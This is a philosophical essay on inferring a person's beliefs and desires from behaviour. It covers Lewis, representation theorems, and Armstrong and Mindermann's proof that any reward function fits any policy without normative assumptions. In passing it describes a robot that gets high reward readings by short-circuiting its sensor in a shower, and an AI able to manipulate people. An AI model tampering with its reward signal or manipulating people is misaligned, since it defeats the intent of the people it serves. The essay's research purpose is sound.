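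To interpret Karl, then, we must assign him beliefs and desires that fit the roles of his states. He must be disposed to act as someone with those beliefs and desires should after taking new evidence into account, whatever course his experience takes. Lewis argued that if one assignment fits perfectly, so do many others, some of them wildly different.

Elliott illustrates the argument with three possible worlds, to which a story can be added. Suppose that a man gives money to a charity abroad and will never hear what became of it. In one world the charity wastes the money, in another it does some good with it, and in the last it does a great deal of good. His life is the same in all three, down to every sight and sound. Here are three interpretations of him, using Elliott's figures:

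| | Wasted | Some good | Great good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful: credence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hopeful: value | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Twisted: credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Twisted: value | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Reversed: credence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reversed: value | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In each case the credences add up to 0.6, which is how confident he is that he will make the gift. To find the value he expects from giving, multiply each credence by the corresponding value, add the results, and divide by 0.6:

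- Hopeful: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7
- Twisted: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7
- Reversed: (0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

The hopeful man thinks his money will probably do some good and wants it to. The twisted man would like it least if his money did great good, and is sure that it won't. The reversed man hopes the charity will waste his money and thinks this is the most likely outcome. All three are coherent and expect the same value from giving, so they will give in the same circumstances.

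Observing more of the man's behaviour wouldn't help the interpreter. He can't choose between the three worlds, because anything he does is compatible with all of them or with none. The same is true of anything he might see or hear, so new evidence doesn't change the ratios between his credences in the three worlds. The three interpretations would therefore have predicted the same choices whatever his life had been like. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on not knowing how rational the agent is, but here the interpreter knows that the man is ideally rational and still can't tell what he wants.

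The argument assumes the agent's basic values never change. If they changed in a way that depended on the agent's beliefs, two interpretations might predict different later choices. Elliott thinks people's values probably don't change systematically enough for this to help much in deciding between the interpretations.

Looking inside his head might help a little, if an interpreter could find separate physical states for his beliefs and his values and work out how those states would act in new combinations. The hopeful man's credences combined with the twisted man's values give 6 instead of 7, and the twisted man's credences combined with the hopeful man's values give 4.5. These differences could in principle show up in choices. But this method can't distinguish the hopeful man from the reversed one, because the reversed man's credences and values are the hopeful man's in the opposite order,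 and every combination the interpreter could try is reversed in the same way.

A difference can matter even if it never affects what someone does or experiences. People care a lot about things they will never find out, such as how their grandchildren's lives turn out. The difference would also matter to anyone who wanted to help the donor. A friend on the charity's board who made sure it spent the money well would be doing what the hopeful man wants and the opposite of what the reversed man wants.

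### Lewis's limits on what people can want

Nobody would seriously interpret the donor as the reversed man. Lewis thought this was because everyday psychology also limits which attitudes a person can sensibly have, quite apart from how they fit his behaviour. He called these limits principles of humanity, and Elliott distinguishes three kinds:

- Basic desires: someone could want a saucer of mud as a means to something else, but a basic craving for one would be unintelligible.
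- Starting assumptions: people find some hypotheses more plausible than others before they have any evidence. Someone who has seen only green emeralds expects the next one to be green, and an interpreter shouldn't credit him with the opposite habit of mind.
- Contents: an interpreter shouldn't attribute a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

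These limits go well beyond consistency, since a man who craved a saucer of mud for its own sake could still maximise expected utility perfectly. They serve the same purpose as the principle that Fodor and Lepore call probity, but they are weaker, because Lewis treated them as presumptions that evidence can override. He was also thinking of human beings, and Elliott is sure that he would have allowed Martians different basic desires.

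Lewis's solution explains why the reversed interpretation is wrong, but it doesn't settle what the donor thinks. Another man might give each of the three results a credence of 0.2 and value them at 5, 7 and 9. Like the hopeful man, he expects a value of 7 from giving, and he is just as reasonable, although he is less optimistic and cares somewhat less about the result. No plausible limit on human desires would exclude one of these men and not the other. Elliott notes that Lewis thought his limits would narrow the possibilities enough, but that he gave little argument for this and said little about what the limits were. Lewis was willing to say that when several interpretations are equally good, there is no fact about which is right.

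### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether a representation theorem could do better. Their interpreter knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla and tries to work out what she believes and wants. They assume that there is a fact about this for her to get right or wrong, and argue that any existing theorem will fail in at least one of three ways:

- Underdetermination: several conflicting interpretations fit Karla's preferences.
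- Inapplicability: the axioms are so demanding that no actual person comes close to satisfying them.
- Inaccessibility: the interpreter would need to know things about Karla that the physical facts don't reveal to her.

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't fully determine its beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider two propositions: that Karla will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December 2020, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen that month. Karla surely thinks one is more likely, but we can't tell which from her preferences.

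The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Let *p* and *u* be Karla's credences and desirabilities, with the zero point set so that a proposition she is already certain of, such as that it will either snow or not snow, has a desirability of 0. Then for a suitable constant *c*, these functions give exactly the same preferences:

- *p*′(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × (1 + *c* × *u*(*X*))
- *u*′(*X*) = *u*(*X*) / (1 + *c* × *u*(*X*))

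The only restriction is that 1 + *c* × *u*(*X*) must be positive for every proposition that Karla considers possible. Suppose that *c* is 0.1, that nothing has a desirability as low as −10, and that she would enjoy snow in London much more than snow in Copenhagen:

| | Credence | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, first interpretation | 0.20 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Copenhagen, first interpretation | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
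| London, new interpretation | 0.32 | 3.75 | 1.2 |
| Copenhagen, new interpretation | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.5 |

The products of credence and desirability stay the same, and so does the order of desirability, but Karla now thinks London is the more likely of the two.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate the problem when they say that this can happen with any two logically independent propositions, provided that neither has a product close to zero. The formula would change both credences by the same factor if Karla found the two propositions equally desirable, so their order could not change. The example therefore works only if she cares which city gets the snow. The ambiguity also disappears if there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, since *c* would then have to be 0. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like that, and it would be odd if only people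 with unlimited desires could have beliefs.

Davidson used a version of Jeffrey's theory to find out which sentences a speaker holds true, so the ambiguity affects his method too. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. If one interpretation gives two sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the interpreter can't tell which one she holds true. The principle of charity is then little use, because the interpreter applies it to the sentences the speaker holds true.

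Savage's theorem does yield a single probability function, but his axioms are not realistic. They imply that for any consequence there is an act that would produce it in every possible state of the world. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have preferences about an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Later work by Gaifman and Liu needs only two such acts, but even two are hard to make sense of. Savage's theorem also has the problem of inaccessibility, because the interpreter has to know how Karla divides up the possible states and consequences.

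Others have removed the ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory by giving the interpreter more information to start with. James Joyce takes as given which propositions the agent is more confident of. That solves the mathematical problem, but it assumes some of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine, to learning that if there is beef, there will be beer. A host can let her choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice could show which conditional she prefers.

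The trilemma is a good reason to doubt that anyone could derive all of a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also present it as an objection to Lewis, but Elliott rejects that objection. Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. He also relied on the agent's evidence and the principles of humanity. And his theory doesn't require Karl to satisfy Savage's or Jeffrey's axioms. Even an ideally rational Karl would need only preferences that fit at least one pair of credences and utilities. The very demanding axioms ensure that no other pair fits.

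This is a fair defence against the charge of inapplicability. But without those axioms, Lewis has to accept that an agent's preferences are compatible with many combinations of beliefs and desires, and he has only the evidence and the principles of humanity to choose among them.

### From choices to preferences

Elliott has another reason to think that representation theorems are of little use in interpretation. The theorems start from preferences, but an interpreter sees behaviour. A rational agent's choice shows which of her options she likes best, but not how she ranks the others. Economists usually fill this gap by asking what she would choose if she had only two options. For example, she prefers tea to coffee if she would choose tea when only those two were available.

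Elliott tests this idea with the case of a cyclist, Karl, who sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. Karl would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other cyclist go around him, and he would rather carry on than stop. To find out how Karl ranks carrying on and stopping, the economist has to imagine a situation in which Karl can't change lanes. If Karl didn't know this, he would try to change lanes. If he did know, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't change lanes either, and decide to stop.

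Suppose stopping is worth 0 to Karl, passing safely 5 and a collision −20. If he is 90 percent sure that the other cyclist will move, carrying on has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so he prefers it to stopping. If learning that he can't change lanes lowers his confidence to 50 percent, the expected value of carrying on falls to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5, and he stops. His choice in the imagined situation is rational, but it is the opposite of his actual preference.

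Lewis's interpreter instead considers what Karl would do if he had different evidence. But to learn how Karl ranks his second and third choices, she would need evidence from which he learned only that he was going to do one of those two things. People always learn much more than that from what they see and hear, and the additional information may change Karl's preferences. Elliott concludes that Lewis underestimated the problem, because choices and evidence leave open what Karl thinks about distant matters and also how he ranks many of his own options.

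The objection is strongest against deriving a whole mind from behaviour. Elliott accepts that people's choices are a reasonable guide to their preferences when the restriction is minor and would barely change their beliefs. An experimenter who offers the woman either a theatre ticket or a coin toss for a weekend in Rome tells her nothing surprising about the world. Ramsey's method can work well for limited questions, such as how likely she thinks rain is, provided that she is rational.

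### Theorems for less rational agents

Real people don't satisfy the standard axioms, and two recent theorems demand less of them. Elliott designed his for agents who often contradict themselves, miss the consequences of what they believe, and fail to maximise expected utility in complicated choices. It uses only outcomes and simple gambles between two outcomes. The agent's main tasks are to:

- rank all these outcomes and gambles consistently;
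- never prefer a gamble to the better of its two outcomes;
- value gambles on the same event consistently, so that if one gamble on rain is worth three quarters of the way from its worse outcome to its better one, all her other gambles on rain are too;
- treat two propositions alike if she believes that they are equivalent.

She must also meet some technical conditions, including a supply of events with a credence of ½. If she meets all the conditions, there is exactly one credence function, and one utility function apart from scale and zero point, on which she maximises expected utility in these simple gambles. Her credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, but the theorem imposes few other restrictions. In Elliott's example, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in *P* and only 0.25 in "*P* or *Q*", although "*P* or *Q*" must be true whenever *P* is.

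People make this mistake when they judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Let *P* be the proposition that she is a feminist bank teller, and *Q* that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. "*P* or *Q*" then just means that she is a bank teller. Savage's theorem can't represent someone who thinks *P* is more likely than "*P* or *Q*", because it allows only credences that obey the laws of probability. Elliott's theorem can, and it provides a way to work out from their gambles how confident they are in each.

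Elliott thinks the least plausible condition is that the agent values gambles consistently, and he shows what happens without it. Suppose she values one gamble on rain halfway between its worse and better outcomes, and another a quarter of the way up from the worse. The theorem then gives an interval from ¼ to ½ for her credence in rain, instead of a single number. Elliott thinks she may still have a precise credence in that range, which she applies inconsistently.

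The theorem requires an interpreter to know in advance which propositions the agent has beliefs about, and to assume that she is neither attracted to risk nor afraid of it. It also starts from preferences, so the difficulty about the cyclist remains. Elliott's agent may be "frequently irrational", but she has to maximise expected utility, at least roughly, in simple gambles. Elliott thinks that people probably come close to this much of the time, but Tversky's experiments on intransitive choice used simple bets of this sort, as do the experiments that produce preference reversals. The theorem therefore makes the assumption of rationality much narrower but doesn't remove it.

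Sven Neth goes further in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, where he proves a theorem for measuring the credences of partly irrational agents who need not maximise expected utility. Credences should be easier to measure than desires in such agents. If someone can win the same prize by betting on rain or on snow, she will normally bet on whichever she thinks is likelier, whether she is cautious or reckless. But if she prefers a theatre ticket to a 50% chance of a weekend in Rome, she may value the ticket more than half as much as the weekend, or she may dislike taking risks. An interpreter could therefore know exactly how likely she thinks rain is without knowing how strongly she desires the ticket or the weekend.

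An observer could try one of these methods on the woman who takes her umbrella on clear mornings. He might offer her a choice between a small sum of money and having someone carry the umbrella for her. If she gave up the money to be rid of the umbrella, that would suggest she carries it out of habit. But he would be assuming that she chooses well when a stranger offers her money and badly when she leaves the house, and a representation theorem for perfectly rational agents can't be used to determine when a less rational agent is choosing well.

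## Can preferences be inferred when the agent's rationality is unknown?

Representation theorems assume that an agent chooses well somewhere, even if only between simple gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption but let the observer know the agent's whole policy and how her actions change the world. The observer lacks only her reward function and her planner, and must pick the right planner-reward pair from all those *compatible* with the policy, meaning those that produce it.

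### Any reward function fits any policy

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then *p* returns π when it receives *R*.

The woman who takes her umbrella every morning might want to get soaked. Her behaviour is compatible with that desire if her planner has her take the umbrella whatever she wants. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce her policy does so for at least one reward function. An observer who wrongly assumes that she is perfectly rational will therefore still find a reward function that fits, and he can't detect his mistake from her behaviour.

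Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward function. The first is that the function's scale and zero point are arbitrary, which is harmless. The second is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve this. More environments may not help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because a planner can make the agent fail differently in each one.

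Assigning probabilities to planners doesn't help either, unless the observer considers some planners more likely than others. Suppose he is considering three reward functions for the woman. She has four possible policies, since she can take or leave the umbrella on grey mornings and take or leave it on clear ones. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4³ = 64 planners. Whichever reward function is hers, 16 of the 64 would have her take the umbrella every day. If the observer thinks all 64 are equally likely, her behaviour has probability ¼ under every reward function, so observing it leaves him exactly as unsure about what she wants as he was before.

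Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about her psychology and may not be what ought to happen. But it explains why they call the missing information a *normative assumption*. This is an assumption about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that an observer needs in order to choose a pair but can't learn from behaviour.

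### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose someone builds a machine to act on the woman's behalf without knowing her reward function. The machine's *regret* is the difference between the most reward it could have got for her and what it did get. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function.

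The proof uses the fact that if *R* is a possible reward function, so is its negative. On the reward function where the best and worst policies' totals are furthest apart, the best policy gets *M*, the worst gets *m*, and the machine's own policy gets some total *v* between them.

- If this is what she wants, the machine's regret is *M* − *v*.
- If she wants the exact opposite, the best total is −*m* and the machine gets −*v*, so its regret is *v* − *m*.

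The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that. For example, a machine might have to choose once whether to hand the woman her umbrella. She values one result at 1 and the other at −1, and the machine has no information about which is which. A wrong choice gives a regret of 2. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever result she prefers, and no method can guarantee less.

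The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for a robot whose reward sensor might be faulty in any way. Suppose the robot gets its highest reading when it stands in the shower. The water may be short-circuiting the sensor, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the readings for cakes may be the false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as the faulty reading. One reviewer of their submitted draft thought this took little work and advised them to emphasise their results about simplicity more.

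*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar proof about a machine that has to name the action someone prefers. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive of observations but the person prefers a different action in each, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, and adding more observations of the same kind doesn't change this.

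These results concern the worst case. If the observer has reason to think one reward function is a thousand times more likely than its negative, he can expect very little regret from acting on it. But he can't get that confidence from the policy, because both reward functions fit it.

### Three degenerate pairs

A planner that ignores what the agent wants seems too silly to take seriously, so one might hope that some general standard of good explanation would exclude it. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. To test it, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that need nothing but the policy itself:

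- The *indifferent* planner returns the woman's actual policy whatever reward function it receives, and her reward is zero for everything. She wants nothing and takes her umbrella anyway.
- The *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and she gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She always does what she likes least.

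The table below adds two pairs. In the first, which is more sensible, she finds the umbrella a burden in fine weather and carries it out of habit. The second is the exact negation of the first.

| Planner | Grey, take | Grey, leave | Clear, take | Clear, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Habitual | 0.5 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |
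| Negated habitual | −0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Under all five pairs, she takes the umbrella every morning. The negated habitual planner finds the worst action for grey mornings and repeats it every day. In general, the negative of a planner *p* treats each reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying −*p* to −*R* therefore gives the same policy as applying *p* to *R*.

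A machine designed to help her would act very differently depending on which pair it accepted. If it accepted the habitual pair, it would offer to look after the umbrella on clear mornings. If it accepted the greedy pair, it would leave her as she is and protect all her habits. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop her from doing everything she now does.

Economists know of a pair similar to the greedy one. They often assume that people choose with some randomness, and that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value (AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality). Suppose the woman took the umbrella on only 80 percent of mornings. If her reward is log 0.8 for taking it and log 0.2 for leaving it, someone who chooses this way will take it exactly 80 percent of the time. Rewards set by the same method can fit any other pattern of choices. But as *Dynamic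 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the resulting reward generally differs from the true one, because it mixes what a person gets from an action now with the value of the situation that the action leads to. So even when the planner is known, an observer can end up with a reward function that just restates the behaviour.

### Does simplicity exclude them?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

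The degenerate pairs turn out to be close to the simplest pairs there are. The reasoning for the greedy pair runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair (*p*, *R*) that is compatible with the woman's policy.
2. A short instruction, "run *p* on *R*", recovers the policy.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy into a reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else.
4. The greedy planner is itself a short program, which compares the rewards for the available actions and picks the highest.
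5. So the greedy pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, whatever the simplest pair is.

The argument for the other two pairs is nearly the same. A program can also turn any pair into its negation by adding two minus signs, and turn it back by adding two more, so a pair and its negation must have about the same complexity. This includes whichever pair we would regard as the true one, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants what she seems to want or the exact opposite.

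These results depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies between languages. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stood for the true pair and every other pair took a million lines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a language as *c*-reasonable if the conversions above never add more than *c* bits. The results follow rigorously for such a language. Deciding whether a language is reasonable enough takes judgement, though ordinary programming languages can express all the steps briefly.

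The size of *c* matters because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A pair that is 20 bits longer than another is therefore about a million times less likely. An observer who uses this rule might give the greedy pair almost no weight, even if it is "among the simplest". The reviewer who thought the regret theorem was old also asked for an upper limit on the constant, for much the same reason. To show that Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair over the true one, Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that the true pair is longer than the simplest pair by clearly more than *c* bits.

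They do show that some other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length would penalize the greedy planner, which consults the policy again for each available action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. The greedy pair can also avoid this penalty if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code and detect the policy inside it. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair.

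Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. An observer could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair for half the situations in the world and the greedy pair for the other half. In his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the result, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks the result suggests, but does not prove, that the methods machine-learning researchers use to keep their models simple would fail too.

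### Is the true pair more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining claim is a conjecture that any pair people would accept as a reasonable account of a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. They can't prove it, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and they say such a definition would probably already solve the problem. They offer three arguments for the conjecture.

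One reason a reasonable pair needs more information than the degenerate pairs is that human error is complicated. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can affect how much she will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to contain the exact size of every such bias, because these sizes determine how far the person's actions fall short of the best ones in every situation. The degenerate pairs don't need them, since a person never falls short under the greedy pair and falls short by the same amount every time under the anti-greedy pair.

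Another argument is that people's judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In one experiment, subjects disagreed about which choice in a famous gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. So a division of someone's behaviour into goals and mistakes seems to depend partly on who makes it. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one.

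The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that these arguments don't show that the true pair is more complex than the simplest program for generating the policy. Human behaviour is itself complex, so even the simplest program for it will be long, and the true pair may be no longer than that.

A chess program shows how this could happen. Suppose it looks three moves ahead and chooses the move that leads to the best balance of pieces. A table of its moves in every possible position would be enormous, so the shortest description of its policy probably contains the three-move search, which is its planner, and the rule for counting pieces, which is its reward function. Constructing the greedy pair would require that same program plus instructions for turning its moves into rewards. The greedy pair would therefore be slightly more complex than the true pair, and Occam's razor would favour the true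 pair. If humans are like this, Kokotajlo's objection succeeds.

Armstrong answers that the true pair carries extra information. He puts this most simply in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her whole policy. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express this as an inequality, *H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π), where *H* measures how uncertain an observer is. But the inequality holds whenever someone who knows the policy is still unsure which pair produced it. It therefore restates the underdetermination and doesn't show how long the shortest program for any particular pair is. Kokotajlo similarly objects that every method of generating a policy, including the simplest, contains more information than the policy.

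In their exchange, Armstrong improved the argument by comparing the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one that represents the person's biases. The second file must be larger unless a simple rule turns the first picture into the second. Kokotajlo replied that such a rule exists if the true pair is what generates the policy. Armstrong accepted that there might be one, but said that someone would have to show it and that centuries of failure to find it are evidence against it.

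Neither of them clearly wins this exchange. Kokotajlo is right that complexity alone proves nothing, and the failure of past searches is weak evidence, since people have also failed to write down many other things that do have a compact description. But the chess program is an easy case because a programmer built it out of a goal and a search, and nobody built people that way. Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor isn't enough, though he defends the possibility that it is. He expects the simplest account of human behaviour to have many parts, with no natural line between those that are the person's goals and those that are only her way of pursuing them.

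He also thinks the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could construct degenerate pairs of these too, such as an empty universe with a law that everything happens just as it does. He asks why Occam's razor should fail for preferences if it works in physics. Armstrong answers a similar question in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. The angel theory is worse than Einstein's, but an engineer who believed it would make all the same predictions, so the mistake would do no harm. By contrast, two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine to do opposite things.

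Kokotajlo points out that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened in other circumstances, and that a degenerate theory gives wrong answers to such questions. For example, if the only law is that everything happens as it does, then publishing nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing. This is a fair reply about laws of nature, and it suggests that preferences are less special than Armstrong thinks.

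But Kokotajlo's objection doesn't rule out the negated pair, even if he is right that a person's true planner and reward function are the shortest way to generate her policy. The chess program could equally be described as scoring each position by how bad it is and choosing the move with the *lowest* score. This description is about as short as the original, because "choose the lowest" is as short an instruction as "choose the highest". Kokotajlo replies that if Occam's razor couldn't handle double negations, it would be useless everywhere. Physics rarely requires it to handle them, because a theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions about every experiment, real or imagined. But it would be disastrous to mistake what someone wants for its opposite.

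### Charity and the degenerate pairs

The rationality requirement handles this problem better. Even its weak form requires an agent to do enough of what would serve its goals. The anti-greedy pair fails this test completely, because under that pair the woman never does anything she wants. Under the indifferent pair, she has no goals. An observer could combine the indifferent planner with another reward function, such as a passion for getting soaked, but that passion would not affect anything she did, and Davidson would say there was no reason to call it a desire to get soaked.

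The negated habitual pair is a less clear case. On the habitual pair, the woman does the right thing on grey mornings and the wrong thing on clear ones, and on its negation the reverse. Each pair has her making one mistake, so an interpreter has to compare how much the mistakes matter. On the habitual pair, taking the umbrella is better by 1.5 on grey mornings and worse by 0.3 on clear ones, and the negation flips the signs. So charity favours the habitual pair, but only because it has the woman getting the more important decision right. If an agent's choices did her as much harm as good, she would look equally rational on a pair and on its negation.

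Charity does not help rule out the greedy pair, because on that pair the woman is perfectly rational. An interpreter who wanted to find as little irrationality as possible would prefer it to the habitual pair. Popper's advice to doubt one's account of a person's aims before doubting her rationality also favors the greedy pair, as does the strongest of Thagard and Nisbett's rules, which is never to judge people irrational.

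A comment on *reward learning summary*, Armstrong's digest of his work on the subject, illustrates the difficulty. The commenter proposes treating a planner as more likely the more reward it would earn on average if given a random reward function. This is a probabilistic version of the principle of charity, based on the idea that evolution favours creatures that are good at getting what they want.

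Suppose each of the four rewards in the umbrella world is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The greedy planner then gets an average reward of 1/3 a morning, because it always gets the larger of two random rewards. The habitual planner gets the larger reward only on grey mornings and averages 0 on clear ones, so its overall average is 1/6 if the two kinds of morning are equally common. The indifferent planner averages 0, the negated habitual planner −1/6, and the anti-greedy planner −1/3. The rule correctly ranks the absurd planners last. But it ranks the perfectly rational planner first, and there is always some reward function that makes this planner match whatever the woman does.

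An interpreter can exclude the greedy pair only by limiting what people can want. If the woman trips over a kerb, the greedy pair implies that she wanted to trip over it at that moment, for no further reason. Nobody wants things like that. Probity, the principle that creatures mostly desire what is good for them, would exclude such a desire, and so would Lewis's weaker limits on intelligible desires. These limits are assumptions about the content of a person's goals, and they don't follow from any requirement of consistency.

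People who think the problem is easy often rely on such limits without noticing. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and argued that this single choice was enough to reject both the anti-rational pair and the pair on which he wants nothing. It seems enough only because everybody knows that people would rather eat a sandwich than be stabbed, which the choice alone doesn't reveal. Armstrong replied that any particular bad pair is easy to exclude, but there are a great many of them, and an observer who had excluded them all would have specified the right one by hand.

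Another commenter suggested requiring only that the reward function be simple and the planner effective. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, including the greedy one, whose reward function is as complicated as the person's behaviour. It is probably the best short rule proposed, but the commenter soon noticed that it tends to pick out simple things that people pursue as means to something else. For example, an observer who followed the rule might conclude that a shopkeeper wants money for its own sake. Someone else replied that the hard part is knowing that such assumptions are always correct and that there are enough of them.

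Gorman and Armstrong give examples of what the missing assumptions might be. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Another is that a person's moral values may count for more than her tastes in food when the two conflict. A third is that she may want others to disregard her unconscious prejudices. The first is so obvious that a programmer could build it into a system without realising. In a talk, Armstrong describes a clickbait filter that removes an article it should have kept. The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it, but he used his own values to decide that the article should have stayed.

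After the talk, Daniel Filan questioned the formal framework because its theorems count anything that affects a person's decisions as a possible preference, whereas people ordinarily mean something richer. Armstrong agreed that researchers need a richer notion, but thought that assumptions about how preferences, knowledge and actions are connected rule out a huge number of possibilities and still leave far too many.

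Even in the simple umbrella example, the agent may like shade or may be acting out of habit. Both explanations give the agent an intelligible desire and a planner that does well enough, so the interpreter cannot choose between them by applying charity or by ruling out strange desires. The interpreter also needs to know how common such habits are and how many people enjoy an umbrella's shade.

### Preferences as a stance

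Armstrong draws a more radical conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He holds that attributing preferences to an agent means taking a stance towards it for some purpose, not stating a fact about the world. People instinctively take much the same stance towards one another, which makes preferences feel like facts.

Armstrong compares this stance with Dennett's intentional stance. He accepts that Dennett can allow for biases and other lapses, so in one sense the two stances are the same. But Dennett's observer wants to predict what the agent will do, while Armstrong's wants to learn its preferences in order to satisfy them. A description that is good for prediction may be useless for learning preferences. An AI system might predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says it "would not be wrong."

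This is also a problem for Dennett. If his later test for belief, which selects the most predictive interpretation, also applies to desires, it cannot choose between the compatible pairs, because they all predict exactly the same behaviour. He could answer that real observers never know the whole policy. Suppose an observer has seen the woman only on grey and clear mornings. The greedy pair predicts nothing about a snowy morning, because its reward function only lists what she has been seen to do. The habitual pair predicts that she will take the umbrella then too. Dennett can therefore explain what is wrong with the greedy pair. But the negated habitual pair makes the same prediction about snow as the original, so he needs the assumption of rationality to reject it.

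Armstrong argues that crediting people with ordinary desires seems to help predict them because evolution gave humans empathy. Empathy works by treating others as similar to oneself, which makes some descriptions easy for us that would be very complicated for anyone else. Norse people found it natural to explain lightning by saying that Thor was angry, although an angry god is far more complex than electromagnetism. For a machine without human empathy, an ordinary account of a person's wishes would be just as complex.

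The commenter Veedrac, whose objections prompted the post, thinks this confuses preferences with a mathematical model of them. One can represent temperature with numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter, and simplicity doesn't determine which to use, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac argues that their own preference for a happy life over one of agony is real, and that anyone who denied it would be factually wrong.

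The comparison works well for the negated pair. Anders Celsius's original scale had water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, and people who understood it still knew that boiling water was hot. In the same way, if the woman's planner always seeks the lowest number, then the numbers measure what she dislikes, and calling them her "reward" misuses the word. On Davidson's and Lewis's views of content, a state that makes its owner avoid soakings can't be a desire for soakings. The original pair and its negation are then two notations for one state of mind, and the only danger is that a machine will misread the notation. But the shade-lover and the creature of habit differ over clear mornings and agree about grey ones, so no change of scale turns one into the other.

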